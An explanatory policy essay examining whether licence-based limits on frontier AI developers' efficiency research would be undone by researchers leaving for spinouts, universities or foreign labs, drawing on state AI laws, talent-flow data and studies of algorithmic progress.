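# Researcher departures, spinouts and post-employment restrictions under research limits on AI developers

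## Research limits that bind firms rather than people

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would restrict what AI companies may research as well as what they may release. In one version, a government licenses the few companies that build the most advanced general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. One condition of the licence forbids these companies (licensed developers) from doing certain research (restricted research). The rule binds the company and applies to employees only while they work there, so a researcher who resigns can continue the same work at a startup, at a university or in another country, unless another law or a contract prevents it.

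Displacement is the movement of restricted research from bound organisations to unbound ones. Governments and employers have several tools that might slow it. Non-competes are contract terms that bar a former employee from working for or founding a competitor for a time. Cooling-off periods bar people who have recently left a post from certain jobs or contacts. Other tools include duties of secrecy, export rules and, the most severe, exit bans, which are government orders that stop a person from leaving the country.

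### Why a limit on computing power leads to a limit on research

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute", measured as the number of arithmetic operations performed on specialised chips. Regulators like compute because they can count it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) notes that developers can estimate compute before training starts and that a model's abilities tend to rise with it. But compute is only one source of ability. Another is efficiency, meaning how much ability each operation produces. Roughly, ability depends on C × E, where C is the number of operations and E is the efficiency of the methods relative to a starting year.

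Efficiency research finds ways for a model to reach a given ability with less compute, so it weakens a fixed cap on training compute. Suppose a government caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations. If researchers then find a method that needs half the operations for the same result, a developer under the cap can build a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10²⁶. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same cap permits what used to take 10²⁷. To hold ability where it was, the government would have to find out how large each gain was and divide the cap by that factor. This problem is the reason for proposals to restrict the research too.

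Drafters of AI laws have already met a milder form of this problem. Existing laws use compute figures to decide who has duties rather than to cap compute, but these figures become outdated in the same way. Bullock and colleagues describe how an early version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried to allow for this by covering both models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and any model reasonably expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained on that many. Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and legislators replaced the second test, which had widened the bill's coverage, with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed it.

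In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They also cite a lecture in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown likened the reasoning approach to a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Part of that gain came from using more compute when the model answers a question, so the operations moved out of the training count instead of disappearing. For a cap on training compute, the effect is much the same as if they had disappeared.

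### Two ways to write the rule

A government that wanted to slow efficiency research could restrict particular organisations or the work itself. An actor-based rule applies only to named or licensed organisations. A content-based rule applies to a kind of work, whoever does it, so it would cover a professor or a hobbyist as well as the largest company. Resigning frees a researcher from an actor-based rule but not from a content-based one. This is an obvious weakness of actor-based rules, and lawmakers would need good reasons to accept it.

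Research limits that bind firms are easier to enforce through inspection than limits that apply to anyone doing a certain kind of research. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten firms in the United States at the frontier, few enough for inspectors to know each one well. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from an American advocacy group, proposes that a dedicated oversight team examine the safety practices of every covered developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Nobody could post examiners in every computer science department, so regulators enforcing a rule based on the content of research would have to rely on tips and published work, and people doing forbidden work can stop publishing.

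A legislature that bans a kind of algorithm also has to describe it, which is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar problem with requiring developers to protect algorithmic secrets from theft. They argue that lawmakers would struggle to specify in advance which algorithms count, and that trying to do so might reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. A ban raises the same concern, because a public list of forbidden efficiency methods would show others which methods to study. An actor-based rule still needs a definition, since the licensed developer must know what to stop doing. But a regulator could keep the details in confidential licence terms and settle doubtful cases with a handful of companies.

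An actor-based rule also does not restrict open science. Academic groups with small budgets have good reason to look for cheaper ways to train models, and a content-based rule could make much of that ordinary work unlawful.

### The case for regulating entities

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the general case for regulating firms in a paper they wrote before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They criticize laws that attach duties to particular models, such as SB 1047, and laws that attach duties to particular uses, such as a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for many decisions made with AI.

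They argue against model-based laws on the grounds that training compute is becoming hard to count. They ask whether the count should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and how it should treat a run that fails halfway and restarts from a checkpoint, or a model that keeps learning after release. Their hardest case concerns efficiency research. A covered model helps discover a better architecture, and the developer uses that architecture to train a successor with so little compute that it falls below the threshold. It is unclear whether the law should cover the successor because a covered model contributed to it, and even less clear if human researchers did much of the work.

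They also argue that some serious risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Rules about models miss both failures, but rules about the firm can cover them. They see frontier AI as more like banking than pharmaceuticals. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory. But they supervise banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous.

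The paper's illustrative spending trigger defines a "covered frontier developer" as an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The spending must go towards general-purpose models with broad, roughly human-level reasoning as an express or foreseeable aim. Ball and Ramakrishnan say lawmakers could change the figure, count only spending on compute, or combine it with a test based on models. They expect a spending trigger to need revision less often than a compute threshold because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do.

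A developer might split itself into several companies to stay below the spending threshold, but they point to existing legal doctrines against such manoeuvres. They worry more about underinclusion, because a rule for the largest spenders will miss dangerous abilities if these spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models.

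Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the form of regulation and decline to take a position on its content, so they are not proposing a ban on research. In their account, the content could range from disclosure duties to something like the oversight of nuclear power plants, with operating licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff. Their argument works better for some of these rules than for others. A duty to publish safety plans or guard secrets is worth imposing on a large developer even if startups have no such duty. But if a ban on efficiency research exempts startups and one of them makes the discovery and publishes it, everyone has it, including the developers that the ban was meant to slow down.

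### Frontier AI law at the end of 2026

American law does not yet provide for a licensed developer of this kind. Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework for AI by September 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Three states have passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

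California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, came first. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and send the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of its own models, by default every three months. The legislature openly left out smaller companies, but acknowledged in its findings that models from such companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

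New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so the scheme is closer to a register than a licensing system. The act exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

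Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as modelled on those two. It adds a yearly audit (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026). California had dropped a similar requirement from its own bill, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly.

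These duties to publish, report and submit to audits do not prohibit any line of research, and they do not bind employees after they leave. The parts of California's law that deal with staff protect them. The Assembly's analysis describes safeguards for employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or breaches.

The federal government has gone further than the states in practice, with less law behind it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered reviewing such models before release, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. On 12 June the government also issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing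 Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. That is a fair description of the limits on releases, since the June measures controlled who could use finished models and when, but the research that produced the models continued.

Several proposals would give federal power a firmer legal basis. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Commerce Department license outside organisations to assess the largest developers, rather than license the developers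 themselves. ARI's blueprint would let senior officials halt a developer's activities, including development, in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Of these powers, this one comes nearest to a research limit, but it depends on evidence of severe harm rather than on the subject of the research. A draft international agreement from 2025 would restrict research directly.

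The laws and proposals differ a good deal in whom they cover.

| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
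| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| ARI's blueprint | At least 10²⁶ operations | At least $100 million on training in the past year |

Most of these combine a test for the model with a test for the firm. They also differ in how they handle efficiency gains. ARI expects the compute figure to lose its meaning as algorithms improve and would have the regulator adjust it at fixed intervals. The FRONTIER Act requires the responsible official to consider algorithmic efficiency when revising the thresholds, but its clause on updates grants only a power to raise them, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

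### A researcher resigns

Suppose Congress did create licences, and a San Francisco developer's licence forbids efficiency research. A senior researcher who has done that work for years could resign and found a startup nearby. A new company founded by people who have left an existing one in the same field is a spinout. This one might begin with $50 million from investors and no revenue. If its training runs stay below 10²⁶ operations, it falls outside every row of the table. SB 53 counts a developer together with its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but the old employer does not control the spinout.

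The researcher could instead take a university post, perhaps in New York, where the exemption for academic research would apply, and publish the results for anyone to use. Or the researcher could move abroad and join a laboratory that no American licence covers.

The research continues on any of these routes, and nobody has broken the rule. The developer stopped when its licence required it to, the researcher never held a licence, and the new employer does not need one. Success in the forbidden research also helps the startup stay below a compute threshold for longer, because each gain in efficiency lets it reach a given ability with less compute.

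## Whether restricted research would move with departing staff

A researcher could lawfully resign and carry on, but that alone does not show how much restricted research would escape the rule. The argument that displacement would defeat an actor-based rule has five premises:

1. Researchers want to continue the work that the licence forbids.
2. They can leave.
3. Someone will fund them.
4. They can do the work outside a licensed developer.
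5. The results matter there, because somebody can use them to build more capable models.

Each premise holds to some degree, so anywhere from a small to a large part of the original research could move elsewhere. No licence of this kind exists yet, so the evidence comes from an ordinary job market, where people also change jobs for reasons unrelated to research limits.

### The wish to continue

Some researchers resign over what they can work on. Jerry Tworek, who ran OpenAI's reasoning-model team, left in January 2026 after nearly seven years. He told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He later explained in an interview that he meant risky fundamental research, which he thought a company focused on measures such as user growth could no longer do (summarised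 in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*).

Tworek then founded Core Automation. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes its aims as new learning algorithms and architectures that scale better than the transformer, the design behind most large language models. These aims are close to efficiency research. As far as Tworek's account goes, OpenAI had not forbidden such work. A change in the company's priorities was enough to make him leave, and a licence condition would be a firmer obstacle to the research.

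Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, may be a second case. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former staff, reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish (summarised in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) presents figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the movement of technical staff. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with the tighter rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened the laboratory's appeal.

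They have not shown that the rules caused the losses. Five current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including large cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. DeepMind was also reorganising around Gemini, its commercial model, in the same years. A researcher who disliked that change might have left even with complete freedom to publish.

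Restricted research may not move with departing staff, mainly because researchers have other interests. Miles Wang left OpenAI in 2026 to start a drug-discovery company. Dina (2026) reports in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that he was in talks to raise $200 million before the company had a name or a product. A researcher who left a licensed developer for work like this would not move any restricted research elsewhere. Others would stay and take a different project at the same salary, and some would presumably agree with the rule.

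DeepMind's AlphaFold2 team, which built a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, offers a rough guide to what happens when an employer moves people off their subject. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original paper's authors over the preceding year, many of them to Gemini. Zeki counts 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left since the paper appeared. Some of the 13 may have left before the reassignments, and at least three joined Anthropic, an unlikely place to continue protein research. Still, close to half the team left within a few years, so a government should not assume that nearly all researchers would stay if they were moved off their subject.

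An actor-based rule also would not discourage departing staff from continuing the research elsewhere, because the work would stay legal for anyone without a licence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban on everyone would cut effort to 1–10% of its former level, largely because the work would become a crime.

### Leaving

Zeki analyzed 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

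These ratios show that people can leave, but not what share of them do, which also depends on how fast the company is growing. A company with *r* arrivals per departure, whose staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year, loses *g* / (*r* − 1) of its staff that year. At two arrivals per departure, the share who leave equals the growth rate. Zeki puts DeepMind's average growth at 27% a year. If that pace had continued into 2026, more than a quarter of the research staff would be leaving each year. At 10% growth, a tenth would be leaving.

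Most of these departures would have left the researcher under an actor-based rule. In the 12 months before the analysis, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A licensing scheme for frontier AI would presumably cover all three companies, so 60% of them would have moved from one licensed developer to another. The two most prominent departures of June 2026 fit this pattern. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his startup's team, which suggests that money alone will not keep a researcher for long.

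The remaining 40% is a poor forecast of how many researchers would move to organisations not bound by a licence. It is too high as a measure of such moves today, because it includes people who went to other large companies or stopped doing this kind of research. But researchers can currently do efficiency research at any of the big developers. If licences ended that option everywhere at once, those who cared most about the work would have a reason to choose a startup or a university instead, and the share going to unbound organisations would rise.

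Departing researchers also tend to bring colleagues. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left around the start of 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that four former DeepMind colleagues joined him in September. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, a system that mastered the strategy game StarCraft II. Hurd likewise told Nolan that research-minded staff set up their own companies and take friends along. A team that already knows how to work together loses less time in the move than its members would if they went to separate jobs. Contracts can delay such moves, and DeepMind has used non-competes with some of its British staff, but its researchers have still founded competitors.

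### Finding the money

In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, which builds AI to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering. By 2 December it had raised $1.2 billion in a seed round. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) puts the founding team at 43 people.

Ineffable had raised a similar sum in the spring. Muvija M reported for Reuters in April 2026 that it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The company existed before Silver was free to run it. Kahn found in British company records that a friend of Silver's had incorporated it in November 2025. Silver became a director in January, after he had officially left DeepMind.

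Google or its parent Alphabet invested in both companies. This matters for licence design because a developer barred from efficiency research could buy a minority stake in a spinout that does it. A minority stake would not normally give the developer control, so under a definition like SB 53's the spinout would not count as part of the developer. The British government also invested in Ineffable, through a programme meant to strengthen the country's AI industry. A foreign government with that aim might be glad to fund research that an American licence had pushed out.

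These are large examples among many. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 new research-led AI companies that raised $40 billion in about three years. More than 40 of their founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier laboratories in its comparison combined. Radical is not a disinterested source, since it invests in such companies and was one of the two lead investors in Discovery Loop. But its examples show how little investors ask for beyond a founder's record. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started in June 2024, raised $1 billion within four months and reached a valuation of $32 billion in less than a year, with no public roadmap.

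Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) questioned whether raising a billion dollars would be enough for the new companies to compete with rivals that spend many times that. The new companies have since raised more, but several have had trouble keeping their staff.

Thinking Machines Lab is the clearest case. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it and raised about $2 billion in July 2025. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all from the founding team, returned to OpenAI. Another co-founder had already gone to Meta. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, suggest several reasons: established companies pay more cash, offer less risky shares and have more chips, and some staff found the startup's product plans unclear. A former OpenAI researcher told them that money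 mattered most. Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including another co-author of the transformer paper. Radical Ventures treats this kind of deal as a middling outcome for these companies.

A researcher who returned to a licensed developer would again be subject to the research limits, so the number of people doing restricted research outside at any moment would be smaller than the number who had ever left to do it. Licensed developers could still offer returning researchers pay and access to chips, but not the freedom to continue the same work.

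The rule itself might also make investors more cautious. They fund a spinout because it could become very large, but at that size it would need a licence. Discovery Loop would pass Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold of $1 billion a year if it spent its whole seed round on research within 12 months. A spinout that passed the threshold would lose the right to do its main work just as it was succeeding. Selling to a licensed developer would also be less attractive if the licence stopped the buyer from continuing the research. Investors could still profit from a small company that licensed its methods to others, but they would make less than they would from a company that grew as large as Anthropic.

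### Working with less compute

A spinout or a university has fewer chips than a frontier developer. Whether it could still do efficiency research depends on how much compute that research needs. The two main studies of this question seem at first to disagree.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. All were used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their methods in unusual detail. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations and the hardware speed used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. About half needed hardware no faster than eight Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in a single server. A cap on total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI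 model, would also have allowed about half.

Inventing the transformer took little computing power. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, used eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Its experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, less than a millionth of the 10²⁶ at which most of the laws and proposals described earlier begin to apply.

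Barnett's figures are low in several ways. They leave out failed experiments, which authors rarely report, and much of the later work that showed an innovation still helped in larger models. They also leave out secret methods at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may have taken more compute to find. The requirements are also growing. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations in the experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity they used roughly doubled each year. Barnett projects that the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. A professor could not easily get that many, but a company with a billion dollars could. But researchers with little compute would probably waste less of it, so the historical figures may exceed what the work required.

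*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how much each innovation helped at different scales of compute. It defines the gain from a new method as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method needs *C* / *f*(*C*) operations to match what the old one achieves with *C*. A small laboratory and a large one benefit equally if *f* is constant, but the large one benefits more if *f* grows with *C*.

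Researchers trained small models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the innovations gave modest gains, typically less than twofold, regardless of scale. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network that handles text one piece at a time, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a moderate level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers. A better division of compute between model size and training data added a 3.7-fold gain. Because gains multiply, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88% of the total they could account for.

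Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the 352-fold figure from very small models across several orders of magnitude, and they acknowledge that it is sensitive to errors in the trend's slope. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier statistical study of published models, had found little sign that methods changed how fast performance improves with scale. But the newer work is based on controlled experiments, and it explains why small-scale tests find less than a hundredfold gain when the earlier study estimated 22,000-fold for the whole field between 2012 and 2023.

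A small team discovered the transformer with modest hardware, and its advantage over the LSTM was already visible in small models, but most of its value came later, when companies trained enormous ones. Research of that kind could move to a startup without much loss. Research on how to divide training compute between model size and data is a less encouraging example for a spinout. OpenAI researchers tried to work out the best division in 2020 and got it wrong, partly because their experiments were too small. A spinout might make a similar mistake, or abandon an idea that works only at scale.

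Frontier developers were increasing their compute every year, so they had good reason to seek methods that suited large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers this as another explanation for the pattern that Gundlach's team found. In the extreme case it considers, ability depends on *C* × min(*E*, *C*) rather than *C* × *E*, where *C* is compute and *E* is the quality of the algorithms in suitable units. Once *E* exceeds *C*, better algorithms don't increase ability until compute catches up. But if developers chose algorithms of this type because compute was growing, researchers under a cap could instead look for methods that work well in small models. Barnett thinks this shift is plausible. Spinouts would be the natural place for it because they have less compute from the start.

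Access to chips still constrains new laboratories, and Radical Ventures considers guaranteed compute harder for them to get than capital. But a spinout without customers can use nearly all its chips for research, while an established developer needs many to run its products. Dean writes that Discovery Loop already runs experiments at a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations. He also says its productivity per person is at least ten times what the team has seen elsewhere, though he does not specify the metrics.

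Part of that productivity comes from AI agents, which have run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on the company's models and infrastructure. Agents make it easier for a few dozen people to continue a programme that once needed a department, and they make chips more important relative to staff. Scher expects compute to be the only scarce input once AI systems can do most AI research. It would then matter much less where the researchers went, and how well a rule about licensed developers worked would depend on who else had the chips and a capable enough model.

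### Startups and universities

Large experiments are harder to continue at a university, but results spread more effectively from one because academics publish by default. A cheaper training method from a university group is available to every developer within months, while a startup can keep the same method secret for as long as it has a commercial reason to.

Universities have contributed useful methods with very little hardware. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh introduced byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces for a model, and helped to develop RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Both are in Barnett's catalogue, and the experiments for each needed less capacity than a single H100. If the median requirement reaches 1,000 H100s by 2028, most departments will not have enough hardware to meet it, though some ideas will presumably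 still need very little.

A developer's employee chooses where to work partly for pay and partly for credit. A researcher who resents an embargo on papers may prefer a university, where the main purpose of the job is to publish. One who wants to test an idea in a large model will need a startup or a well-funded foreign laboratory. Scher expects academics and other researchers with few resources to make progress either slowly, with many people contributing, or through a completely new approach. That seems right for work that needs repeated large experiments, but a single inexpensive paper like the transformer paper would be enough to undermine a fixed compute cap.

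A government worried mainly about rival companies overtaking its licensed developers would watch startups. If it wanted to prevent anyone from developing the restricted methods, it would have to worry about universities too.

### Whether the results matter outside

An efficiency method does not advance the frontier until someone uses it in a large model. The spinout could do this itself. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is a precedent for a spinout becoming one of the leading developers. But it needed years and very large investments from companies such as Google and Amazon, and it would have qualified for a licence long before then. Spinouts are therefore hardest for the rule to handle when they can afford to train a strong model but are still small enough to escape coverage. SB 1047's minimum training cost was $100 million, so a company with a billion-dollar seed round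 could plausibly afford a run near that scale.

Most of the new laboratories will not reach the frontier. By January 2026, according to Kahn and Goldman, Thinking Machines had released only one product, a tool for adapting other people's models, and Safe Superintelligence had released no model. Even Radical Ventures, which has reason to be optimistic, expects most of the new laboratories to fall short.

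A spinout that stays small also gains less from its own discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a similar period. At the frontier, the gain from algorithms was thousands-fold. If that pattern continues, a spinout's larger competitors would gain the most from its methods, and they could buy or copy those methods or hire the staff back.

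A licence could also forbid developers from using methods they were not allowed to invent, whoever had invented them. For an international agreement, Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for large training runs to check that it contains no new methods from prohibited research, and a licence could require a similar review. This would be easier than finding every small experiment, because the largest clusters of chips are hard to hide. It would not cover clusters in countries outside the scheme, and inspectors would have to be able to recognise a new method.

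### How much research would remain

The premises about wanting to leave, being able to leave and finding money determine how many people continue the work outside. The premise about compute determines how much they get done. A simple formula combines them:

residual research = (share who leave to continue) × (their productivity outside relative to inside)

The following cases are illustrative. The numbers are assumptions, chosen to be roughly compatible with the evidence above.

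| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Affected researchers who leave | 20% | 45% |
| Leavers who continue the work at an unbound organisation | 20% | 90% |
| Share who leave to continue | 4% | about 40% |
| Productivity outside relative to inside | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Residual research | 1% | about 30% |

In the low case, most leavers join other licensed developers or change subject, as many do now, and the few who continue the restricted research lack the compute to test their ideas properly. The high case uses the rate at which the AlphaFold2 authors left and assumes that nearly all of the leavers go because of the rule. It also assumes that whole teams move together and that investors give them enough chips to work at three-quarters of their former pace.

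The effect on a compute cap depends on how research effort turns into progress. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. If licensed developers do all of this research, and progress (on a logarithmic scale) is proportional to effort, then with residual research *R*, efficiency grows by a factor of 3 to the power *R* each year. After five years, the gain is about 1.06-fold in the low case and 5.2-fold in the high case, compared with 243-fold with no rule. In the high case, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would then allow models that had previously needed about 5 × 10²⁶.

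Assuming that progress is proportional to research effort probably overstates how well the rule works. Researchers at competing developers often duplicate one another's work, so losing most of the researchers may not prevent most of the discoveries. If progress is instead proportional to the square root of effort, the five-year gain rises to about 1.7-fold in the low case and 20-fold in the high case. A regulator who had planned for a fixed cap would then be off by a factor of 20 in the high case, which is a large error but still far smaller than the error with no research limit.

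Counting people can also mislead. Discovery Loop's 43 staff equal about 0.2% of the 20,900 people in Zeki's analysis, but three of the 43 hold the ACM Prize in Computing, one of the field's main awards. The company's founders include some of Google's most influential engineers. If the best researchers are the most likely to leave, because investors compete to fund them, the share who leave should be weighted by contribution.

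The calculation also leaves out everyone who never worked for a licensed developer. For instance, DeepSeek itself had developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek's model, although he warns that companies tend to cite their own work. Research in China and at universities would continue regardless of resignations, and departing staff would add to it. How much they added would depend partly on what they remembered of their old employer's methods, since a researcher who knows which experiments failed can skip them.

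## What departing researchers know and how it travels

A researcher who leaves a licensed developer may take four kinds of knowledge. Files include code, experiment logs, training data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Short secrets are facts a person can pass on in a sentence or two, such as which of two training methods works better in very large models. Knowledge of failures is memory of what the former employer tried without success. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, such as a feel for whether a training run that has started to go wrong will recover.

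Employers and governments can control files far more easily than anything in a person's head.

| | Can the employer identify it? | Can the leaver return it? | Can a rule forbid its use? | Does it fade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Yes, often from download records | Yes, though hidden copies may remain | Yes, and a search of computers can prove a breach | No, though files go out of date |
| Short secrets | Yes, if the employer can list them | No | Yes, but a rival may find the same idea alone | Hardly, because they are easy to remember |
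| Knowledge of failures | Partly, from experiment records | No | On paper, but skipping an experiment leaves no trace | The details do, but the main lessons last |
| Tacit knowledge | Only roughly | No | Only by keeping the person out of the work | Slowly, without practice |

Trade secret law covers files and secrets that can be stated briefly, and sometimes knowledge of what failed, but no law can make a person forget. Employers may also struggle to specify what they want to protect, because it is harder to list everything a researcher has concluded from three years of failed experiments than to identify training code.

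A recruit's memory of failed experiments should become more valuable as experiments grow. Suppose a team has *n* plausible methods for solving a problem, exactly one of which works, and tests them one at a time in random order. On average it needs (*n* + 1)/2 tests. If a new recruit remembers that *k* of the methods failed elsewhere, the average falls to (*n* − *k* + 1)/2, which saves *k*/2 tests. With 20 methods and 15 remembered failures, the team needs 3 tests on average instead of 10.5. That saves about a week if each test takes a day on one server, and more than seven months if each takes a month on 1,000 chips.

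Memories of failed experiments can also mislead. A method may have failed because of a bug or because the test model was too small, and a team that trusts the old result won't retest the method to find out.

### Skills that pass from person to person

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain and who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis's article for a CIA journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that Polanyi had a political purpose. He thought that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had endangered the freedom of science, and he opposed state planning of research in Britain. He argued that officials could not manage research well because they could never possess the personal knowledge it depends on. A government that wanted departing researchers to hand back what they know would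 face the same difficulty.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge moves between laboratories. In 1970, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he began following scientists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser from a laboratory in Quebec. Although the journals contained very good information about it, everyone who worked only from the articles built something that looked like a laser but produced no beam. Those who succeeded had all spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one.

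The obstacle turned out to be a wire that was too long. The circuit diagram showed a large capacitor, which stores electric charge, connected to the laser's top electrode. Anyone reading the diagram would naturally put this heavy part on the bench, too far below the electrode. A long wire has a high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser could not work with it. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too. Collins reported in *The TEA Set*, his 1974 paper on the project, that advice from go-betweens who had never built a working laser did not help.

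Nobody had kept the wire secret. Once somebody understood the problem, what had been tacit knowledge became a fact that anyone could pass on in a one-sentence email.

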